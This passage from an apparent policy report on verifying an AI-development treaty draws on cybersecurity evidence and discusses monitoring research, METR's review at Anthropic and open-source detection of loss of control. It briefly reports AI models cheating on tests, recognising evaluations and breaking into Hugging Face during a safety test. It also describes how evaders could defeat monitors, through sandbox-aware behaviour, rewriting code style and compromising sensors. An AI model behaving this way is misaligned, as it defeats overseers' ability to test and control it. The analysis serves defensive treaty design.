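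Of the four jobs, detecting a break-in is the most like looking for a hidden training run. The other three also matter for a treaty, because a monitor's sensors and logs run on software that an evader may try to break into.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The best-controlled measurements come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), the first systematic analysis of the contest, calls it the largest so far for fully autonomous security systems. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code for these flaws and wrote patches to fix them, all without human help. The table combines figures from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

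| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | 5 | 28 |
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | About two thirds | About four fifths |
| Real flaws found by chance | 1 | 18 |

The systems got much better at both finding and fixing vulnerabilities in a year, and improved slightly more at fixing them. The two rounds used different programs, so some of the change may come from the choice of challenges. In the final, the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

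The real flaws were harder to repair. Twelve were in Java programs and six in C programs. The teams produced 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C flaws. Three of the 11 came without proof that anyone could trigger the flaw. On planted flaws, the systems had done about equally well in both languages. Six C flaws is a small sample, but the difference suggests that results on planted flaws may overstate how well the systems do on real ones.

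DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but several teams could succeed at the same task. The final round cost $359,000, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one team found. That is still affordable, since companies pay outside researchers anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

The contest did not test the slowest part of the work, which is getting patches released and installed. A patch earned points once the organizers accepted it. Outside the contest, the software's maintainers have to agree to the patch and publish it, and then every user has to install it.

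### The race to install a patch

A published patch also helps attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it fixes. WordPress, the website software, received a security update on 17 July 2026. ELLIO, a company that runs decoy servers to attract attackers, recorded the first probe at 08:12 UTC the next morning and a mass campaign by midnight. Within four days, its 700 decoys had logged more than 11,500 sessions from 241 addresses. Site owners therefore had less than two days to install the update before the mass campaign began, though decoy data can't show how many real sites the attackers broke into.

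Many attacks start before a patch is released. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attacks in 2025 began, on average, about seven days before the patch came out. The figure comes from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. It covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few flaws that spies had used secretly for months could make the average much earlier.

System owners also leave some flaws unpatched for years. GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic, lists a PHP flaw cataloged in 2012 among the targets of the heaviest campaigns in its data. Trying an old attack takes almost no effort, so the traffic doesn't show how often the attack works, but attackers evidently still think it worth trying.

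A simple formula shows how the two speeds interact. Suppose that half of the remaining systems install a patch every h days, and that a mass attack starts a days after the patch comes out. The share of systems still exposed when the attack starts is:

2^(−a/h)

In an invented example, h is ten days, meaning the share of systems still exposed halves every ten days. If the attack starts after 30 days, an eighth of the systems are still exposed. If AI lets attackers start after one day, 93% are still exposed, and owners would have to cut h to eight hours to bring the share back down to an eighth.

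If attackers and owners speed up by the same factor, the share doesn't change. But AI can do much of the attackers' patch analysis, while owners often have to wait for people to check that a patch won't break anything before they install it.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, these speeds mattered for PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

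*Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026) reconstructs the history from accounts by the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, and the security firm Wiz. A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while following up on an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs. Work stopped and restarted over months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the security team's decision-making and lack of resources.

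On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. Wiz found its first flaw on 19 August with help from Google's and OpenAI's models, and within two days it confirmed attacks on two widely used website systems. OpenAI also reported the problem independently. Three groups reported the same weakness within weeks of one another, so attackers with similar tools may well find it too.

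Patches came out on 21 October, about ten weeks after Calif's report. Part of that time was spent getting them to the largest web hosts before the public release. Word still leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Poireault (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that Amazon had detected an attempted attack on 17 October. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) thinks secrecy largely held and that the early attackers either stole details of the flaws or found the flaws independently.

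*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates support this, since Calif's report came 67 days before the first attack anyone has described. But an earlier attack may have gone unnoticed.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes large-scale exploitation attempts that began soon after the patches came out. Around 26 October, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoys but no real breaches, and the publicly available attack code didn't seem to work. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gave a similar account.

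Reports of real damage followed within days. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, cites GreyNoise's count of at least six successful attacks by 29 October and relays a claim that a suspected Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government. A day later, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported that attackers had taken full control of some firewalls but had not compromised any WordPress site. More than 22 million exposed systems were potentially affected. In November, attackers combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to plant data-destroying software on Check Point network security devices (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploited in Destructive Check Point Gateway Attacks*). Ten days after that report, a related flaw reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability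 Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

Defenders therefore seem to have prevented mass break-ins but not targeted ones. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed. AI helped expose the danger, but early delivery to the big hosts also protected many sites, and the flaws were hard to exploit. Whittaker says defenders were lucky and might not be next time.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Mandiant has the longest series on how long break-ins go unnoticed. Since 2011, the company has published the median dwell time (the time between a break-in and its discovery) of the intrusions it investigates. As SecurityWeek points out, the figures come from real incidents, not surveys. The figures in the table come from SecurityWeek, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*, Intelligent CIO Europe, Security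 MEA's *FireEye releases FireEye Mandiant M-Trends 2020 report* (2020), Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* and SiliconANGLE (2024).

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Share of cases involving ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – |
| 2014 | 205 | – |
| 2015 | 146 | – |
| 2017 | 101 | – |
| 2018 | 78 | – |
| 2019 | 56 | 14% |
| 2020 | 24 | 25% |
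| 2022 | 16 | 18% |
| 2023 | 10 | 23% |
| 2024 | 11 | – |
| 2025 | 14 | – |

From 2011 to 2023, the median time to detect an intrusion fell about 1.36-fold a year. The median is a seriously flawed measure of defenders' progress because it also falls when ransomware becomes more common, even if defenders get no better at detecting intrusions. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to announce themselves. In 2025, the attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases.

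Suppose every ransomware attack comes to light after five days, and other intrusions take between 0 and 100 days, with every duration equally likely. If 14% of cases are ransomware, the median time to discovery is about 42 days. If that share rises to 25%, the median falls to about 33 days, even though neither kind of intrusion comes to light any sooner.

In this example, the change in the mix lowers the median by about a fifth. The real median fell by more than half between 2019 and 2020, when the ransomware share rose by as much as in the example. It also fell from 24 to 16 days between 2020 and 2022, although ransomware became less common. Defenders therefore probably did improve, but the series can't show by how much.

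The median also leaves out intrusions that nobody has discovered. If investigators get better at finding spies who broke in years ago, those cases enter the data with very long dwell times and push the median up. This may have contributed to the rise in 2025. That year, victims detected 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 43% in 2024, while the share that attackers announced stayed at about 14%. Mandiant attributes the longer median mainly to more cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

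Both of those groups had a median dwell time of 122 days, almost nine times the overall figure. They are a better guide to a secret AI program than ransomware gangs are, because they also try to stay hidden. A 100-day training run would end before the typical spy in Mandiant's data was discovered. In the case of PHP2Shell, a spy who broke in on 17 October and stayed hidden for 122 days would be discovered in mid-February 2027.

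Some intruders go undetected for much longer, an average of 393 days in cases involving a backdoor called BRICKSTORM. Attackers install it on network devices that can't run ordinary security software. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, they have already deleted the record of how it began. Monitors who keep old records have an advantage here, as they do with hidden messages.

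This record provides little evidence about AI so far. Mandiant found attackers using AI in 2025 but did not consider it the direct cause of that year's breaches, most of which still came from human and organizational failures.

### Programs that behave while someone is watching

Malicious software, or malware, has an even longer history of evasion. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) begins this history with scanners that looked for known patterns in a program's code. By the 1980s, malware writers were already changing how the code looked without changing what it did.

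Defenders then began running suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where analysts can watch them without risking real damage. Malware authors responded with programs that look for signs of a sandbox and act harmlessly if they find any. Analysts made their sandboxes more realistic, and the malware's checks became more sensitive. Aonzo and colleagues conclude that neither side has won and that the contest never settles.

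Evading sandboxes became harder when businesses moved much of their everyday work onto virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Sandboxes often run on virtual machines, so malware could once treat a virtual machine as a sign of monitoring. Now, malware that stays dormant on all virtual machines would miss many of its intended targets. Monitors of AI chips could benefit in the same way if inspections looked like normal operation.

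Attackers can also adapt by changing channels. As automatic filters improved, email phishing fell from 14% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while deception by telephone rose to 11% and became the second most common way in. The filters' detection rate could have kept improving while attackers moved to a channel the filters didn't cover.

### Intrusions that used AI

In the cases investigators have described so far, people generally ran the intrusions and used AI to speed them up. In early 2026, Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, discovered a Chinese-speaking crime group that used AI at most stages of its attacks on web servers. The evidence included AI-written instructions, scripts and troubleshooting notes. Talos thinks such tools let groups attack more targets with less expertise.

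Two of the PHP2Shell intrusions also involved AI. In the suspected Chinese campaign, the attacker took over 25 servers, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The security company Dream reconstructed the campaign after recovering the attacker's tools and activity logs. In the other intrusion, attackers reached password data at a European government body and left signs of having used an AI agent, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

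In the Talos and Dream cases, most of what investigators learned about the attackers' methods came from material the attackers had left behind. An attacker who deleted the scripts and notes might have looked like a skilled human team, so the number of known cases is a minimum. Nobody can yet say what share of intrusions involves AI, or whether victims take longer to notice intrusions that involve it.

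AI can also create new traces. Mandiant describes malware that queries a language model while it runs, to help it avoid detection. A commercial provider of the model can search its own records for these queries. But another program in Mandiant's cases used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, which may make its activity harder to distinguish from the owner's.

### A discovery that helps both sides

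Cryptography shows how a single advance can help monitors and evaders at once. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results about lattice cryptography that an unreleased Claude model had found. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers use hard problems about them to protect data against future quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. Software checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

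The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. If an exponential method takes 2^n steps for a problem of size n and a quasi-polynomial one takes n^(log₂ n), they take 2^256 and 2^64 steps at n = 256, and 2^512 and 2^81 steps at n = 512. Defenders usually respond to better attacks by using longer keys, which would help much less against the quasi-polynomial method.

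The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack doesn't break the two lattice standards the US government has adopted, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards. The US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in them.

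Monitors need digital signatures for the tamper-proof chip readings and location checks described earlier. If an evader could forge signatures, false readings would look genuine, and better analysis of those readings wouldn't help. The three supportive papers therefore help monitors by giving them better reasons to trust some of the schemes they might use. The attack also helps them if it leads them to avoid a weak scheme in time.

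Timing matters more for chips than for websites, because a website can switch to a new signature scheme through a software update, while a chip with the scheme fixed in its circuits may need replacing. The switch may also be urgent. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that US officials called the same week for a faster move away from the cryptography now in use because of separate, unpublished discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A treaty that relies on signed readings should therefore require equipment whose signature scheme inspectors can replace.

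### Do defenders gain in the end?

The case for optimism is that defenders can repair a flaw once and send the repair to everyone, and can search their own code before release, while attackers have to wait. If AI makes this search easy enough, developers could remove most flaws before attackers can look for them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts such a phase when both sides search thoroughly. DARPA's results show that automated repair can keep up with automated discovery under contest conditions, and the contest's rules require the finalists to release their systems as open-source software.

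The pessimistic case is about what happens after flaws are discovered. Between 1 July and late October, the PHP Foundation published 15 confirmed flaws and received more than 100 further reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Someone had to read every report, and Whittaker notes that reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. AI has therefore added to the workload of the people who are hardest to replace. Even when they finish a patch, attackers can begin to exploit the flaw within a day, and some owners never install the patch.

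These arguments partly concern different software. The optimistic one is persuasive for a browser or cloud service that a wealthy company maintains and updates automatically. The pessimistic one better describes old routers, small volunteer projects and equipment that nobody has updated in years. Defenders could soon gain the advantage in well-maintained software but remain at a disadvantage elsewhere until owners replace the old equipment. AI could also reduce maintainers' workload by helping to sort false reports and test patches, but the PHP figures suggest that this help hadn't caught up by October.

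A treaty monitor's own equipment could easily end up in the second group, because rival states would want to examine each update for spying tools before allowing it into a data center. The attacks on firewalls and gateways show that devices meant to protect networks can themselves become targets. An evader could likewise attack a network tap or sensor first, and if the evader gained control of it, the monitor would see only what the evader chose to show.

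### What carries over to AI monitoring

The main reason to expect defenders to win in software is that they can search the complete code and fix a flaw once for every copy of the program. Treaty monitors searching for hidden data centers largely lack these advantages. They see only a small part of another country, and finding one site doesn't help them find the next unless its records or staff lead them there.

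The cybersecurity record applies better to declared data centers. If researchers discover a disguise that fools a chip detector, the monitor can retrain the detector and install the new version at every site, much like a software patch. Inspectors would still have to agree on the update, and the old version would keep missing violations until it was replaced. The formula for exposed systems also works here if a is the time an evader needs to learn a new disguise and h is the time it takes for half the remaining detectors to receive the update.

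Security teams also get far more practice than monitors of a compute treaty would. ELLIO's decoys logged thousands of hostile sessions in a few days, so analysts can test a new detector on fresh attacks almost immediately. There might be only one serious treaty violation in ten years, or none that anyone notices, so monitors would have to practice on staged violations, as in the test programs engineers are now setting up.

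Decoys could carry over too. The attacker comes to the decoy, so the defender doesn't have to guess where the attacker is. In export enforcement, investigators could pose as sellers of restricted chips and see who tries to buy. They would learn little about a state that already has its chips, but they could find buyers whom a search of buildings would miss.

The cyber record also supports Daley's warning that a detection rate means little unless the delay is also known. In Mandiant's data, victims detected a larger share of intrusions themselves in 2025 than in 2024, but the median time to discovery increased. A treaty body could likewise find more violations while taking longer to find them.

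## Watching research and code

Security teams can practice on thousands of real attacks, but monitors of a rule against AI research would have far less evidence to work with, because a new idea may need only one person and one server. Some treaty designers still want such a rule. Every gain in training efficiency shrinks the site an evader has to hide, so slowing the research could help monitors more than a better satellite would.

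### A treaty that covers ideas

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty of this kind. It is the MIRI proposal behind the 16-chip registration limit in Rahman's simulation. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces the proposal's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and supervises runs above 10^22. Better algorithms would erode both limits, so the treaty also restricts four kinds of research:

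- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- distributed or decentralized training that could take place outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. A treaty body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision, and could change the categories later.

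To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or work on related ones. Monitors could also track where these people work and place auditors inside the riskiest organizations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. If credible information pointed to a particular site, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

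Such an inspection needs consensus on the treaty's executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. The draft would apparently let either country block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a similar inspection, but no state has ever demanded one.

### How small can forbidden research be?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could plausibly interview the companies' technical staff every year, but they couldn't interview everyone with basic knowledge, and someone in that larger group might develop an entirely new approach to AI.

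*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 mechanisms that could help enforce a research ban. The mechanisms rely mainly on a few sources of evidence.

| Source | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publications and public code | Open defiance, or a topic that suddenly goes quiet | Secret projects publish nothing |
| Hiring and employment | Specialists gathering at one employer | Small teams hardly need to recruit |
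| Internal code, logs and research documents | New training methods | Covers only organizations that admit inspectors |
| Code for large training runs | Methods that inspectors have not approved | Misses training in hidden data centers |
| Interviews | Contradictions between colleagues | Some people lie well |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | A small, loyal team may not produce one |
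| Tests of new models | Unexplained jumps in ability | Needs access to the model, which may recognize the test |

Aaron Scher of MIRI expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against secret projects, and automated checks to work best at declared organizations. Scher and Thiergart also judged whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective. Scher contributed to all three works, so their agreement is not independent support, and none of them reports a trial.

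Monitoring chips is a poor way to detect early research. Scher cites a study which found that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the size of the largest cluster that could go unregistered under the proposed treaty, so an evader could do this kind of research on hardware that nobody has to declare.

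The later stages are easier to see. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of every sizable training run on monitored chips and look for new methods. A secret project could still invent a better algorithm, but using it in the largest data centers would risk discovery. This check seems the most promising of the 28 because it doesn't require the monitor to find the researchers.

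Fear of punishment could matter as much as detection. Scher informally estimates that criminalizing frontier AI research would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Suppose a tenth of the effort remained and efficiency gains slowed in proportion. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall 1.12-fold a year instead of threefold. In the earlier example, a site that the monitor can't reliably find could match the 10^27 FLOP run after about 31 years instead of three. Even a ban that some people break could therefore be very useful. But Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it concerns people and companies, whereas AI systems may soon do much of the research.

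### Objections to the ban

Inspectors would often have to judge where a piece of research might lead. A cheaper way to train a model that reads X-rays may also make a general-purpose model cheaper to train. This puts AI research in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where arms control agreements are almost nonexistent. Scher does not settle exactly what a treaty should prohibit.

The methods are also intrusive. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work devices, polygraphs, sting operations and secure workplaces where staff can't bring their own phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

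The law is also unsettled. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether this secrecy violates free speech.

Scher and colleagues call the research restrictions regrettable but necessary. They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That will persuade few readers who doubt that superintelligence is near. Their other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that if efficiency keeps rising, monitoring will eventually have to cover the chips in everyone's computers, which would be far more intrusive than watching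 several thousand specialists.

### Software that reads the records

AI could make the checks at declared organizations much cheaper. Scher proposes that AI systems screen all code, and perhaps also experiment logs and research documents, and pass on only what is relevant to compliance. The systems in DARPA's contest searched 54 million lines of code, so the volume should be manageable. But those systems were searching for security flaws, and an input that crashes a program proves that a flaw is real. No equally clear test exists for whether a training method is new or would advance general-purpose AI.

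Scher reports no trial of such a review and names two unsolved problems. Outside inspectors would have to confirm that the review happens whenever it should. They would also need to know that the reviewing system is competent, can't be tricked and isn't sabotaging the checks. If both sides trusted the same AI inspector, it could read everything and report only a verdict. Scher and Thiergart think this would be very useful but would require favorable advances in AI.

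Software could also look for missing publications. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An AI system could follow every author and topic in a field at once.

It is only conjecture that a drop in publishing would reveal a secret AI project, and silence is already common in the field. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 named contributors to six major models, but they could not count contributors at Anthropic and xAI because those companies had disclosed too little. A laboratory that never published much can start a secret project without any visible change.

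### Whose code is it?

A monitor may want to know whether a program came from a researcher who supposedly left the field. Programmers have recognizable habits, such as how they name variables and arrange loops. In 2015, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues used these habits to identify who wrote programs from a Google coding contest. Their classifier picked the right programmer out of 1,600 94% of the time.

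Four years later, Erwin Quiring and colleagues tested two methods of this kind against software that rewrote programs without changing what they did. The methods' accuracy at identifying which of 204 programmers had written a program fell from over 88% to 1%. The software could also imitate another programmer's style, so an evader could use it to frame an innocent person.

Both experiments used contest programs that each had a single author. Research code often has several authors, and AI now writes much of it, so personal style probably reveals less about who wrote the code than it did in 2015. Language models probably also make rewriting easier. These are inferences, since neither experiment involved AI-written research code.

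A research ban depends more on the method used than on who wrote the code, and rewriting code in a different style doesn't change its method. A program has to run a forbidden algorithm to benefit from it, so a reviewer who runs the program and tracks how the model's weights change has a better chance of detecting the algorithm than one who only reads the code. But computer scientists have proved that no procedure can always determine whether two programs do the same thing, so any automatic reviewer will fail on some disguised programs.

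### Fewer witnesses

Whistleblowers and interviews work only if somebody knows about the violation. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 members, the chance that at least one reports it is 98%. With 20 it is 33%, and with five only 10%. The 2% is invented, but a smaller project is less likely to be reported whatever the exact figure. If AI lets five people do the work of 200, the monitor loses most of its potential witnesses.

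Scher thinks most AI research currently needs both human experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems can do it. Anyone can copy such a system, and a small one may run on consumer hardware. But AI systems leave records of their work, and monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Classifiers could scan the inputs and outputs of systems on declared chips for signs of forbidden research. An evader might disguise the work or move it to undeclared chips, and would need relatively few of them.

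Ideas are also easy to move. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. Someone can memorize a one-page description and carry it out of a laboratory, or hide it in the kind of innocent-looking text that no detector can recognize. Theft of a large model's weights is easier for a network monitor to detect because copying them means moving hundreds of gigabytes or more.

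### METR inside Anthropic

This year Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, study from inside the company how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

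METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used an index of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

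People with less access had reason to conclude otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone could argue from the public models alone that little had changed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

| What an observer could see | What it suggested about the acceleration |
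|---|---|
| Public models | A single jump with the Mythos model, and otherwise arguably none |
| Public version of the August report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version of the August report | Just under twofold, though more than twofold was plausible |
| Internal models and data | About twofold |

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. The public wording was literally true of that number, but METR suggested that "roughly twofold" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

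Anyone can compare how fast benchmark scores rise in two periods, but outsiders didn't have the internal models' scores. An earlier review had run into the same problem. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied on a survey with a small sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

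The public is now in a similar position with METR's own findings. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check it. Even with access, METR couldn't settle everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

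Coe and Vaynman described the same problem between states, where evidence that would reassure a rival might also help it. Anthropic had invited METR in but could still decide what the public saw. A rival government could expect to be shown much less. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which it can do with an American company but not with a foreign one that has no presence in the United States.

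### Can outside testers keep up?

METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If the company was working at twice its old pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about five months. Most outside testers get much less time. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had only days to examine a model before its release, down from weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits.

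Harder tests also cost more. One testing company wanted to build a benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that the short deadlines and limited access result from companies cooperating voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side". Models have also begun to cheat on tests and to recognize when they are being evaluated. Axios relied on the accounts of testers, who have an interest in longer deadlines and better access, so the article is weak evidence of how fast testers are falling behind. A law could require more time and unrestricted access, but models recognizing tests is a technical problem.

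Testing just before release may also come too late. The week before the article was published, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests, before any outsider has seen the model. Some testers therefore want to start during training.

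### What open sources can add

Monitors who have no access must rely on public traces. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about using such traces to detect AI systems that operate outside human control, and rated 12 traces by how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Secret research is a different target, but some of the evidence is the same.

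| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post, showing manipulative or disobedient AI | High | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories | High | Medium |
| Traffic to the companies that run AI models for others | Medium | High |
| An AI system copying itself or making unexpected connections | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
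| Nonstop activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents from conversations that users shared. These incidents show how AI systems behave in public use, so they provide little evidence of what a laboratory does internally.

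Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources can reveal anomalies and help justify access to closed ones, but can't by themselves detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Many of the most revealing records, such as internal logs, belong to the companies. Operators also leave fewer external traces when they move AI systems from cloud services to their own machines, and an evader would have strong reason to do so. The ratings are expert judgments that Bollinger and colleagues couldn't test against a real loss of control, because nobody has confirmed one.
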